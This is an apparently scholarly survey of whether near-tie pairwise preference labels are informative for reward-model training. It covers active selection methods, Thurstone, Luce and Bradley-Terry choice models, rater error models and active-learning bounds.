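Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods, including entropy sampling, choosing the largest predicted gap, a batch version of BALD and two versions of D-optimal design. Reward models labeled the pairs in place of raters. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the responses came from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They repeated each run with five random seeds. In every round, a method could choose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000. They then measured how well the trained reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

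The two D-optimal methods did best on both measures and varied least between runs. In a small example with a two-dimensional reward and simulated raters, entropy sampling chose pairs along the reward's contour lines, while D-optimal design chose scattered points and used many of them as anchors, often comparing several points with the same anchor.

Most methods improved when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, and entropy sampling improved the most. This fits the earlier argument about pairs that differ a lot and still tie, because equal-scoring answers to different prompts usually have very different features, while equal-scoring answers to the same prompt are often near-duplicates. It is unclear whether people could answer such questions, since a rater would have to decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a good poem.

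Zhao and Jun used human labels from Anthropic's recorded comparisons and had each rule select which labels to reveal, 50 at a time. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model and averaged the results over 50 runs. Training on the labels selected by their greedy rule gave the best predictions of held-out human labels. D-optimal design started well and then improved little, while entropy sampling lagged at first and ended up close to the greedy rule.

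In this test, which used real human labels, choosing predicted near ties did no lasting damage. But the pool may have been unusually favorable to the rule, because Anthropic's researchers had already dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which may have removed many of the hardest pairs.

Zhao and Jun also had each trained reward model pick the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. Their rule did better than all five alternatives at three label budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

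In their simulation, entropy sampling failed for a reason unrelated to rater mistakes. They built a pool of 60 easy pairs, on which raters would split between 65/35 and 73/27, and 40 hard pairs, on which they would split 51/49 or 52/48. The easy pairs varied in many features, but the hard pairs differed along only one direction. Every simulated label followed the Bradley-Terry model. Entropy sampling used its labels on the hard pairs, so it learned about that direction but little about the others. After 20,000 labels, it had determined which option was preferred in far fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice.

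Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, are sceptical of active selection in general. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on labels without a separate reward model. It measures reward implicitly, by how much more likely a response has become than it was under the starting model. They took labels from reward models and OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and ran each setting with three seeds.

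The study is sometimes relevant to near ties only as a contrast, because the rule it tested favors pairs that are far from tied. The rule first selects the prompts on which the language model's responses are most unpredictable, as measured by entropy, and then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted gap. This entropy does not measure how evenly raters would split.

On harmlessness prompts, the active rule and random choice each had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations of three language models and four judges. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice did better for all three models. For Qwen3-1.7B, its win rate was 85 percent, compared with 66 percent for the active rule. One query-and-update cycle took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds without it.

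The active rule did help where training was prone to collapse. Gemma-2B, trained on labels from a weak reward model, lost 12 percentage points on standard benchmarks with random pairs and 0.4 with selected ones. The loss with random pairs had a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds. High win rates are also unreliable in such runs. In one, Gemma-2B ended up returning only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70 percent.

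### Ranking school essays

Schools use paired comparisons to mark work that is hard to score, such as essays. Teachers see two essays at a time and pick the better one, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a ranking. Each essay has its own score, so in theory the most informative pairs are essays with similar scores.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of choosing the next pair, using simulated judges. Each item had a true ability, with a spread of 15 marks between items. In every comparison, the judge saw both abilities with random noise added and picked the item that appeared higher. The team varied the noise from almost none to a standard deviation of 10 marks, the number of items from 5 to 25, and the number of comparisons per item from 5 to 30, and ran each combination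 50 times.

Entropy sampling produced the best rankings at every noise level up to 5 marks, but at 10 marks KG-SSR did better. For each possible pair, KG-SSR calculates how far apart the estimated abilities would be, relative to their uncertainty, after either answer. It then picks the pair with the largest expected improvement. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that entropy sampling chooses pairs based on noise when outcomes are unreliable. Even at 10 marks, entropy sampling gave the better estimate of how uncertain each item's rank was.

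The highest noise level, 10 marks, is the most relevant to language-model data because two simulated judges would then agree on about 74 percent of randomly chosen pairs, close to the 72 percent that Stiennon and colleagues reported for two of their raters. At 5 marks they would agree on about 86 percent. The simulated judges' mistakes roughly follow a Bradley-Terry model, so entropy sampling lost its lead without any unreliability on near ties beyond what that model predicts.

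In a further experiment, the team replaced some of the answers with coin tosses, regardless of how close the pairs were. With 10 items, 100 comparisons and 5 marks of noise, entropy sampling put only about 4 percent of pairs in the wrong order even when 30 percent of the answers were coin tosses. KG-SSR could keep the share of wrongly ordered pairs to 5 percent or less only with up to 10 percent coin tosses. This is encouraging for entropy sampling if raters are careless at a constant rate. The experiment did not cover raters who guess mainly on close pairs, in which case a rule that selects close pairs would collect far more than its share of guesses.

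Teachers have used this kind of selection in adaptive comparative judgement, where software chooses the next pair based on the judgements so far. Pollitt, one of its proponents, argues that this makes marking more efficient. Jayasinghe and colleagues also cite Bramley, who found that choosing pairs adaptively biases the statistics and makes the ranking look more reliable than it is. The usual measure of reliability, scale separation reliability, estimates the share of variation in the essays' scores that reflects true differences in quality.

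Adaptive choice can inflate the reliability measure. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the teachers decide each comparison by tossing a coin. After a few rounds, some essays will have won more often by luck. If the software then pairs essays with similar records, few later comparisons test whether the early winners are really better than the early losers. The gap between their scores remains, and it raises the measured reliability as if it were a difference in quality. Random pairing would keep matching early winners with early losers, and the gap would shrink.

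Reward models are also affected when later questions depend on earlier answers. Zhao and Jun's guarantee relies on confidence intervals that are valid only if the pairs were chosen independently of the labels used to fit the model. Their full algorithm therefore chooses pairs adaptively, then collects a new label for every chosen comparison and fits the final model only to the new labels.

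## Models in which the preference itself varies

Fisher information depends on the probability that a rater picks A, regardless of why the same two responses get different labels. In one family of models, nearly a century old, the preference itself varies between occasions or between people, so every label correctly reports what someone preferred at the time.

### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

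The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens several times does not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression of its excellence, that this impression fluctuates, and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at the time.

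Thurstone spaced his scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal distribution. The centre of the distribution is the specimen's scale value S. Its standard deviation σ is large for ambiguous specimens, which strike people differently at different times. His law is

S₁ − S₂ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x is the share of judgements for specimen 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve (0 for 50 percent, 0.61 for 73 percent), and r is the correlation between the two specimens' fluctuations within one comparison. If all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, the right-hand side simplifies to 1.41x, in units of σ. This simplest version is the Bradley-Terry model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

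Thurstone's 1927 paper already contains an implicit case for near ties. He pointed out that shares of 0.55 and 0.99 are not equally reliable measures of the distance between specimens, and he weighted each by the inverse of its squared standard error. Up to a constant, that weight is the squared height of the normal curve divided by p(1 − p), which is the Fisher information for a normal link function. For the same number of judgements, a pair that splits 55 to 45 gets 8.8 times the weight of a pair that splits 99 to 1. Thurstone used the weights to analyse data he already had, not to choose new pairs.

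Unequal ambiguity makes it harder to infer the gap between two items from how raters split. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another paper from 1927, Thurstone imagined three specimens, A, B and C, each 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before. People prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71 percent of the time, yet the second gap is 1.5 times the first. The Bradley-Terry model uses one noise level for all items, so it would give two equal gaps. Likewise, a gap that splits raters 70 to 30 on two clear responses can split them 55 to 45 on two long, ambiguous ones, if judgments of the long ones fluctuate about four times as much.

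### From Luce's axiom to Gumbel noise

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached almost the same predictions without any theory of impressions. His choice axiom is a rule about observed frequencies. Removing some options leaves the odds among the others unchanged. If people choose three summaries 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, then without the third they should choose the first 50/80, or 62.5 percent, of the time. The axiom implies that every option has a positive strength and wins in proportion to it, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula. Luce expected the axiom to hold for simple decisions. Hamilton and colleagues recount that he thought the result of a complex decision made in stages would probably depend on how people grouped the options along the way. A rater who first checks two long answers for accuracy and then compares their style is deciding in stages.

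Economists call the general idea random utility. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random part, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. Block and Marschak developed the theory around 1960, and Daniel McFadden turned it into a practical tool for predicting how people travel. Looking back in Access Magazine, McFadden describes tastes that vary across people, with a tipping point at which they switch from one alternative to another. Attributes of the alternatives, such as cost, determine that point. In this version each person may be perfectly consistent, and the probability of a choice is the share of the population that makes it.

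The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the random parts are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, for which P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). Write a for exp(r(A)) and b for exp(r(B)). The chance that B's total is below t is exp(−b·e^(−t)), and the density of A's total at t is a·e^(−t)·exp(−a·e^(−t)). Multiplying the two, integrating over t and substituting z = e^(−t) gives

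P(A beats B) = ∫₀^∞ a·exp(−(a + b)z) dz = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

The Gumbel curve also has a possible psychological explanation. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards a normal distribution, and Thurstone's model follows. If only the strongest stimulus determines the impression, then for many kinds of stimuli its distribution tends towards a Gumbel distribution, and the Bradley-Terry model follows. Hamilton and colleagues trace this argument to Thompson and Singh (1967).

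Pairwise labels can hardly show which noise distribution is correct. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that distributions other than the Gumbel also produce the Bradley-Terry formula exactly for pairs, and that identifying the Gumbel requires choices among three or more options. The normal and logistic curves, suitably rescaled, never differ by more than one percentage point, so telling them apart would take thousands of labels on a single pair. The choice of curve matters little for the value of near ties. A pair that splits 99 to 1 carries 4 percent as much information as an even pair under the logistic curve and 11 percent as much under the normal curve.

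### Disagreement as a measure of strength

Suppose a rater always prefers A to B and B to C. The labels would be the same whether the rewards for A, B and C were 5, 4 and 0 or 5, 1 and 0. If the rater's preferences instead vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the first set of rewards makes A beat B 73 percent of the time and B beat C 98 percent of the time. With the second set, the percentages are reversed.

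The difference affects what a language model should do. If one model always gives response B and another gives A half the time and C the other half, the second model's average reward is 2.5, which is lower than B's reward in the first case and higher in the second. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter, and they can be inferred from the raters' inconsistency.

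In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) described several ways to interpret a subject who picks A today and B tomorrow. A theorist can call one of the answers an error or read every reversal as indifference, although Davidson and Marschak thought the second approach would probably make indifference "all-pervasive" in practice. They instead used the inconsistency to define utility by how often people choose each option. Under their definition, the utility gap between a and b is at least as large as the gap between c and d exactly when people choose a over b at least as often as c over d.

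On this definition, the 27 labels that go against the majority in a 73 to 27 split are as much a part of the measurement as the other 73. If a developer deleted them as mistakes, the best-fitting gap for that pair would rise from 1 to infinity. Replacing each set of three independent labels with their majority vote also inflates the gap, to a lesser extent. It raises a 73 percent share to 82 percent, which increases the gap from 1 to 1.5, and it would increase a gap of 3 to 5.

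In these models, a reward gap is how strongly raters prefer one response to another, on average, divided by how much their judgments vary. If that variation halved while their average preferences stayed the same, every gap would double. A developer who pools careful and careless raters therefore mixes gaps measured in different units.

Noise is less essential when reward depends on a few known features. A developer could ask a perfectly consistent rater how much extra length is acceptable for one fewer error, adjusting the length until the answer flips. The flip point shows how the rater weighs length against errors, and each question halves the remaining range. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) proved in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that a learner who can choose the pairs can recover such weights efficiently, with or without noise. A learner who cannot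 choose them may fail even when every answer is correct, because there may be no pairs near the flip points. They contrast this with an earlier result by Zhu and others, in which Bradley-Terry noise makes the weights learnable from pairs the learner did not choose, provided the pairs differ in enough directions.

Noise can also make learning harder. Ge and colleagues studied a learner who cannot choose the pairs and only wants to predict which item is truly better. They proved that this learner can learn efficiently without noise, but not with Bradley-Terry noise unless something limits how close the pairs can be. They call a label that contradicts the true order "misreported", although their formula is that of the random utility model, in which such a label is a sincere preference.

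### Drawing a whole ordering at once

Davidson and Marschak saw that their definition fails when one option is always chosen. Everyone always prefers 6 cents to 5 cents and $5,000 to nothing. If equal frequencies always meant equal differences in value, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000. They quote an old rule from psychophysics, that "equally often noticed differences are equal unless noticed always or never".

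Near-duplicate responses can behave like the two sums of cents. If one response is a copy of another with a spelling mistake corrected, the gap in quality is tiny, but nearly everybody will pick the corrected version. Independent noise cannot produce this agreement, because it would often make the misspelled copy seem better by chance. Thurstone's law can produce it if the impressions of the two responses have a high correlation r. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and each impression has a standard deviation of 1. If the impressions fluctuate independently, raters choose the better response 56 percent of the time. If the correlation is 0.99, for example because a rater's passing mood affects both impressions almost equally, they choose it 92 percent of the time. A small difference in quality therefore need not lead to a nearly even split, and a reward model that assumes independent noise will overestimate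 the value of the correction.

Random-preference models avoid the problem in another way. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* describes Loomes and Sugden's 1995 version, in which each person has a set of complete preference orderings and draws one at random for each decision. A rater may value brevity on one draw and thoroughness on the next, but if every ordering ranks the corrected copy above the one with the spelling mistake, the rater always chooses the corrected copy.

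A model that lets the preference itself vary can produce choices that don't fit any set of scores. Suppose a rater draws the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. The rater then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Given equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the Bradley-Terry model assigns all three responses the same score and predicts a 50-50 split on pairs that split 67 to 33. Entropy sampling would therefore select these pairs as near ties, although they are not.

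A developer can detect such failures without knowing the noise distribution. If 60 percent choose A over B and 65 percent choose B over C, the definition of utility that Davidson and Marschak use requires at least 65 percent to choose A over C, a condition they call strong stochastic transitivity. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a specific share, 74 percent, because it multiplies the odds. Either test needs many labels on each of the three pairs, which reward model data rarely include.

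### What uncertain decisions reveal

A separate argument for near ties applies even when the preference is fixed. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider someone who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Their running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the chance of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating. The doctor therefore treats whenever q is at least c.

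An observer who knows q for each patient can find c by looking for the point where the decisions switch. If every patient clearly is or clearly is not having a heart attack, all sensible doctors act alike and the observer learns nothing about c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case, for some value of c, any method will miss by more than a set margin at least half the time, however many decisions it observes. With uncertain cases, the observer can estimate c to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, from

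m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how densely the cases lie around the threshold. If the patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes 74 decisions to find c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

At the threshold the two expected costs are equal, so the cases that determine c are near ties for the doctor. Raters meet similar cases when they compare a confident answer that may be wrong with a cautious one that is less useful. If they knew whether the confident answer was correct, nearly all would make the same choice. Because they don't know, their choices show how much they mind a false claim.

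The theorem makes strong assumptions. The observer knows the distribution of cases, and so the chance q in each one, and the doctor minimises expected cost and switches exactly at c. Laidlaw and Russell relax the assumption about the doctor to cover those who ignore some of the evidence, such as an ECG, but the doctor still applies a fixed rule. All the uncertainty is about the facts, and the doctor would give the same answer tomorrow. This is why the required number of decisions grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε², the usual rate for noisy votes. A doctor who misjudges the chances by a few percentage points will sometimes treat at 8 percent and refuse at 12, and then no single threshold fits all the decisions.

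They acknowledge that people probably find decisions near the boundary hardest, and describe a tension between questions that are easy to answer and questions that identify the preference. So the result shows that some near ties are necessary for learning an exact trade-off, but not that people answer them well.

### Two camps that look like a tie

Thurstone developed his law for one person who judges the same pair many times. He thought it could also apply to a group whose members each judge the pair once, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the specimens.

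Suppose half the raters have a reward gap of +3 between A and B, and the other half have a gap of −3. The first half choose A 95 percent of the time and the second half 5 percent, so A gets 50 percent of the choices overall. Nobody is close to indifferent, but the single reward gap that best fits their choices is 0. The average log loss at that gap is 0.69, no better than a coin toss, whereas separate scores for the two groups would reduce it to 0.19.

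A mixture can distort other splits in the same way, as the table shows. The last column gives the chance that a rater repeats the earlier answer when judging the pair again with fresh noise.

| Raters' actual preferences | Share choosing A | Gap in a single-score model | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a gap of 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Half have a gap of +3, half −3 | 50% | 0 | 91% |
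| Everyone has a gap of 1 | 73% | 1 | 61% |
| 73% always choose A, 27% always B | 73% | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, the gap of 1 reflects only how many raters prefer each option. It would still be 1 if the majority cared ten times as much about the choice. Disagreement therefore indicates how strong a preference is only if the raters who disagree differ by chance alone.

A single score also undervalues compromises. Suppose the first camp gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of −1.5, the second camp does the reverse, and both give a third response, C, a reward of 0.5. C's average reward across the camps is 0.5 higher than A's. But when comparing C with A, 27 percent of the first camp and 88 percent of the second choose C. Overall, 57 percent choose C, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.3 in the Bradley-Terry model.

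*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over ratings for each response. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of fixed shape. A response that raters either love or hate can have a distribution with two peaks, and the paper presents this as a way to capture disagreement between annotators. But the model draws the two responses' ratings independently. If A and B each have peaks at 2 and 9, it predicts that both will often get high ratings together, even if the raters who love A are the ones who dislike B. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models. Accuracy here means how often the model picks the preferred response, so these gains do not establish that the peaks match real groups of people.

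### Why the account favours near-tie labels

If preferences vary as the Bradley-Terry model describes, raters need no special skill to label a near tie, because the information formula already accounts for all the noise. In that case, filtering out weak preferences discards useful data unless the two responses are near-duplicates.

This conclusion requires the preference to vary independently in every label. If it varies only between people, as in McFadden's version, asking the same person again adds no information. A hundred labels on one pair from ten raters with firm views are then only as informative as ten labels, and the standard error of the share preferring one option is 16 percentage points instead of 5. Comparisons taken from one rater's ranking likewise reflect a single draw of that rater's preferences if the rater's mood stayed the same throughout.

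The link function also has to be accurate near zero. Thurstone assumed that people report even the smallest difference between two impressions in the correct direction. He admitted that this is probably not quite true of very small differences, but he expected the effect to be minor and ignored it. If raters chose at random whenever the difference they perceived was smaller than 1 on the reward scale, the information from a label on an exact tie would fall from 0.25 to 0.15.

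## Models in which the rater makes mistakes

Another explanation for inconsistent labels is that one item is better and the rater sometimes picks the other by mistake. The standard for "better" may be the task's instructions or the rater's own settled preference.

Treating the noise as error does not by itself change how informative a near tie is. The economists Hey and Orme assumed that people choosing between two gambles compare their values but measure the difference with a random error. In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) write that a person picks the left-hand gamble whenever V(L) − V(R) + error is above zero, where V is the true value. Thurstone's model predicts the same choices, so a label has the same Fisher information whether the random part is a passing preference or a mistake.

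Near ties lose value only if raters make further mistakes on top of the Bradley-Terry curve. Write σ(Δ) for that curve, and suppose the rater forms a Bradley-Terry judgement but then records the opposite with probability η. The chance of a label for A becomes

F(Δ) = (1 − η)σ(Δ) + η(1 − σ(Δ)) = ½ + (1 − 2η)(σ(Δ) − ½).

At an exact tie, F is ½ whatever η is. Mistakes reduce the information because they flatten the curve, so a small gap changes F less.

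### The same mistake rate on every pair

The simplest assumption is that the error rate η is constant. *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Harless and Camerer, 1994) uses this assumption to compare theories of how people choose between gambles. Each theory predicts a definite choice, so a single contrary answer would refute it if there were no allowance for error. Economists call this kind of error a tremble.

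In a model with a fixed error rate and no Bradley-Terry noise, people choose the gamble they prefer except for a fixed share of mistakes, which are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one. If one label in ten is wrong, the majority of three independent labels is right 97 percent of the time, however small the gap between the gambles.

With Bradley-Terry noise added, constant error is equivalent to a rater who guesses on a share ε of comparisons:

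F(Δ) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)σ(Δ).

Half the guesses are right by luck, so a guessing rate of ε = 0.2 corresponds to an error rate of η = 0.1. By the general formula, squared slope divided by variance, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.16 at a gap of 0, from 0.105 to 0.045 at a gap of 2, and from 0.045 to 0.011 at a gap of 3.

Mistakes remove a larger share of the information from distant pairs than from near-ties, because the rare votes for the worse item reveal the size of a large gap. Without mistakes, 47 votes in 1,000 would go to the worse item at a gap of 3. With ε = 0.2, 138 would, and 95 of those would be mistakes. In the earlier example with a single feature, the best gap for learning the weight shrinks from 2.40 to about 1.8.

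A developer who fits the plain Bradley-Terry model and ignores the mistakes also underestimates large gaps more than small ones. A true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.78, and a true gap of 3 as 1.83. A constant error rate therefore can't explain why near ties would be bad data, since if anything it does more harm to comparisons with large gaps.

Carbone and Hey tested whether people seem to make mistakes at a constant rate. They used Hey and Orme's records of 80 people who each answered 100 questions about pairs of gambles twice, several days apart, with the order shuffled and left and right swapped the second time. One randomly drawn question was played for real money. Carbone and Hey fitted nine theories of choice to each person's answers, once with constant error and once with measurement error, and penalised theories for extra parameters.

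Constant error generally fitted better when combined with a suitable theory, but people differed sharply. For two of the four people whose rankings the paper prints, all nine constant-error versions beat all nine measurement-error versions. For another, measurement-error versions took eight of the top nine places. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one error model to suit everyone would be seriously misleading. Their search algorithm could have missed the best fit for constant error, in which case that model fits even better than they report.

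Mistakes should cluster on close pairs under a measurement-error model, but not under a constant-error model. At least when choosing between gambles, some people seem to make mistakes about equally often on easy and hard questions, as the constant-error model predicts.

Robotics researchers often simulate constant error. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with several simulated raters, each of whom compares two clips of a robot using the task's true reward:

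- One always prefers the clip with the higher reward.
- One does the same but flips 10 percent of the answers.
- One follows the Bradley-Terry model.
- One reports a tie when the rewards differ by less than a threshold.
- One skips pairs in which neither clip earns enough reward.
- One gives more weight to the end of each clip.

The two learning methods, tested on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, coped fairly well with the perfect rater, the tie-reporting rater and the skipping rater. They often did poorly with the rater who flipped answers and the one who followed the Bradley-Terry model. On the hardest walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, learning from the tie-reporting or skipping rater worked better than learning from perfect forced choices.

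The benchmark also has a result in favour of near ties. In the test with the four-legged robot, the tie-reporting rater and a budget of 2,000 comparisons, ensemble disagreement and entropy sampling drew more ties than the other selection rules but still produced the best-performing robots. However, this rater recognises every small gap and reports it as a tie. None of the raters has a separate mistake rate that rises as the gap shrinks, so the benchmark cannot show what happens when people guess on close pairs. Researchers still use it. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) used B-Pref noise to test a method for personalising robots. For 12 simulated users, the noise clearly lowered the method's score on one task and left it about the same or slightly higher on three.

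### Mistakes that become more common as the gap shrinks

Now let the mistake rate depend on the gap:

F(Δ) = ½ + (1 − 2η(Δ))(σ(Δ) − ½).

If η(0) is 0.3, the slope at zero falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and the information falls from 0.25 to 0.04. The rest of the curve depends on how quickly the mistake rate falls as the gap grows. For example, if η(Δ) = 0.3·exp(−|Δ|), the mistake rate is 11 percent at a gap of 1 and 4 percent at a gap of 2. The information then peaks at 0.19, at a gap of about 1, and a near tie gives about a fifth as much.

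At a gap of 2 the information is 0.127, higher than the 0.105 in the plain Bradley-Terry model, even though the rater makes more mistakes. This is because the mistake rate now varies with the gap, so the vote share carries more information about the gap's size. A developer can use this extra information only if they know the function η, which in practice nobody does.

Finding the better item also takes more labels. For a gap of 0.2, the earlier calculation gave 384 labels. Constant error with ε = 0.2 raises the number to about 600, and this gap-dependent error raises it to about 1,500.

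Plain inconsistency can look like gap-dependent error on near ties. A rater who follows the curve σ(0.4Δ) has the same slope at zero as one with η(0) = 0.3, but is less consistent on every pair, and the developer would account for this by measuring all gaps in larger units. To show that raters do worse on near ties than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, a researcher has to compare close pairs with distant ones.

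A chain of responses can be used to test whether the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices. Suppose six responses are spaced 0.2 apart in reward. With the example function, raters pick the better of two neighbours 52.5 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply along the chain, so the best response should beat the worst 62 percent of the time, but the true figure is 68 percent. For this discrepancy to reach 1.96 standard errors, the researcher would need about 1,560 labels on each of six pairs, and a single chain in ordinary reward model data has too few labels for that.

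Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. This person is given 401 cups that range from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last. Luce worked out when such preferences fit a numerical utility combined with a just noticeable difference, below which the person cannot tell two options apart. This theory is separate from his choice axiom. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, says Luce proposed two theories of imperfect discrimination in the late 1950s.

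The two theories differ greatly on how informative near ties are. Suppose the first and last cups are 4 units of reward apart, so that neighbours differ by 0.01. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would take about 154,000 labels to determine which of two neighbouring cups the drinker prefers. With a fixed threshold, no number of labels would be enough, because the choice curve is flat at 50 percent for every gap below the threshold. Its slope there is zero, so the labels carry no information.

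Mu and colleagues used a threshold of this kind for their simulated rater. It removes more information from near ties than a threshold on the *perceived* difference, which left an exact tie with an information of 0.15 because perceptions vary and even a tiny true difference sometimes feels large enough to judge. Whether near ties provide little information or none depends on which kind of threshold people have.

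### What learning theory proves

Theorists have asked how much a learner gains by choosing its questions if the rater's answers become noisier near the boundary between the two answers. For example, a rater may prefer a longer summary up to some length and a shorter one beyond it. The learner can ask about any length x and wants to find θ, the length at which the rater's answer switches. When x is close to θ, the comparison is a near tie.

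Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, describe the noise by how fast the vote moves away from 50 percent:

|chance of one answer − ½| ≈ c · |x − θ|^(κ − 1).

The exponent κ measures how flat the curve is at the switch. The table gives the best achievable rates for n labels, without constants and logarithmic factors. "Error" is how much more often the learned rule disagrees with a fresh label than the ideal rule does.

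| Curve where the answers switch | κ | Error, chosen questions | Error, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump, as with a fixed preference and constant error | 1 | falls exponentially | 1/n |
| A sloping line, as in the Bradley-Terry model | 2 | 1/n | 1/n^(2/3) |
| Momentarily flat, like a cubic curve | 4 | 1/n^(2/3) | 1/n^(4/7) |
| Ever flatter | towards infinity | towards 1/√n | towards 1/√n |

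To reduce the error to 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 chosen labels or 32,000 random ones with a sloping curve, and 32,000 chosen or 178,000 random ones with the cubic curve. The advantage of choosing labels shrinks from a factor of 32 to under 6, and it disappears as the curve gets flatter.

Gap-dependent error with η(0) = 0.3 leaves a slope at the boundary, so κ is still 2 and active learning keeps its faster rate. But the constant c falls to 0.4 of its former value, which multiplies the number of labels needed near the boundary by about six. Castro and Nowak think a sloping curve is the most likely case in practice, because small errors in measuring x would smooth out a jump. A rise in mistakes near the boundary can therefore make random questions better only if it flattens the curve there.

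Even with a sloping curve, their method avoids querying exact ties. The learner queries only points on a grid, and if one of those points lies on θ, its labels are useless. The method therefore splits the budget over three slightly offset grids and accepts an answer that two of them produce. It also requires κ and c in advance.

Choosing the questions helps less when there are many features. If the boundary can be any smooth surface, the rates become n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 2)) for chosen questions and n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 1)) for random ones, where ρ is one less than the number of features, divided by the smoothness of the boundary. With κ = 2 and ρ = 10, the exponents are nearly the same, at 0.167 and 0.154. This probably understates the gain for reward models, which usually impose more structure on the boundary.

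*Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) gives another negative result, for problems in which more than one rule can be the best possible. This happens when the vote is 50 percent for every question in some region, so either choice is equally good there. If the questions are spread almost evenly over the feature space, no active learner can improve on the random rate across this wider class of problems. Castro and Nowak's condition excludes such regions because it requires the vote to move away from 50 percent as soon as x moves away from θ.

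Du and Ling (2010), in *Active Learning with Human-Like Noisy Oracle*, also studied active learning from raters who err as people do. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, then allowed the rater to decline to answer. For example, two raters might each give a real answer with a probability proportional to the question's distance from the boundary, but one guesses the rest of the time and the other declines. Ignoring constants and logarithms, finding θ to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 questions with the rater who guesses and 100 with the rater who declines.

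Yan and colleagues explain that a refusal, unlike a wrong label, cannot mislead the learner. Refusals also become more frequent closer to θ, so the learner can find θ from their frequency alone, even if the labels it gets are very noisy. This benefit depends on the refusal rate continuing to rise. If the rater declines 68 percent of the time at every point from 0.2 to 0.4, refusals in that range don't indicate where θ lies, and the learner has to rely on the noisy labels.

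### Errors that lean one way

All the mistakes so far leave the better item with at least half the votes. Carbone and Hey note that measurement error with a mean of zero assumes people do not lean towards the left or right option. If they do lean, the curve shifts sideways:

F(Δ) = σ(Δ + b).

Here b is the pull towards A from something that should not count, such as its position on the screen, length or formatting. Suppose A is better by 0.1 but b = −0.5, a bias against A. Raters then choose A only 40 percent of the time. If A were better by 2, it would still win 82 percent of the time with this bias, compared with 88 percent without it.

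Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong about the near tie. A single label favors the better item 40 percent of the time, the majority of nine labels does so 27 percent of the time, and the majority of 99 does so only 2 percent of the time. By about the seventeenth label, the bias in the estimated gap is larger than its random error.

Fisher information can be high even when an offset b distorts the labels. At an exact tie it is 0.235, close to the maximum of 0.25, because it measures how precisely the labels determine Δ + b, not the gap Δ alone. A developer who knows b can subtract it to get Δ. Otherwise, labels on that pair alone cannot separate Δ from b.

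Calibration checks can also miss the problem because they average over many pairs. If every pair has a gap of 0.1, and a bias of 0.5 favours the better item in half the pairs and the worse item in the other half, raters choose the better item 52.3 percent of the time overall. This is close to the 52.5 percent that the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

Position bias is easy to deal with. If the developer shows each item first to half the raters, the bias averages out with only a small loss of precision. With a bias of 0.5, the information at a tie falls from 0.25 to 0.22.

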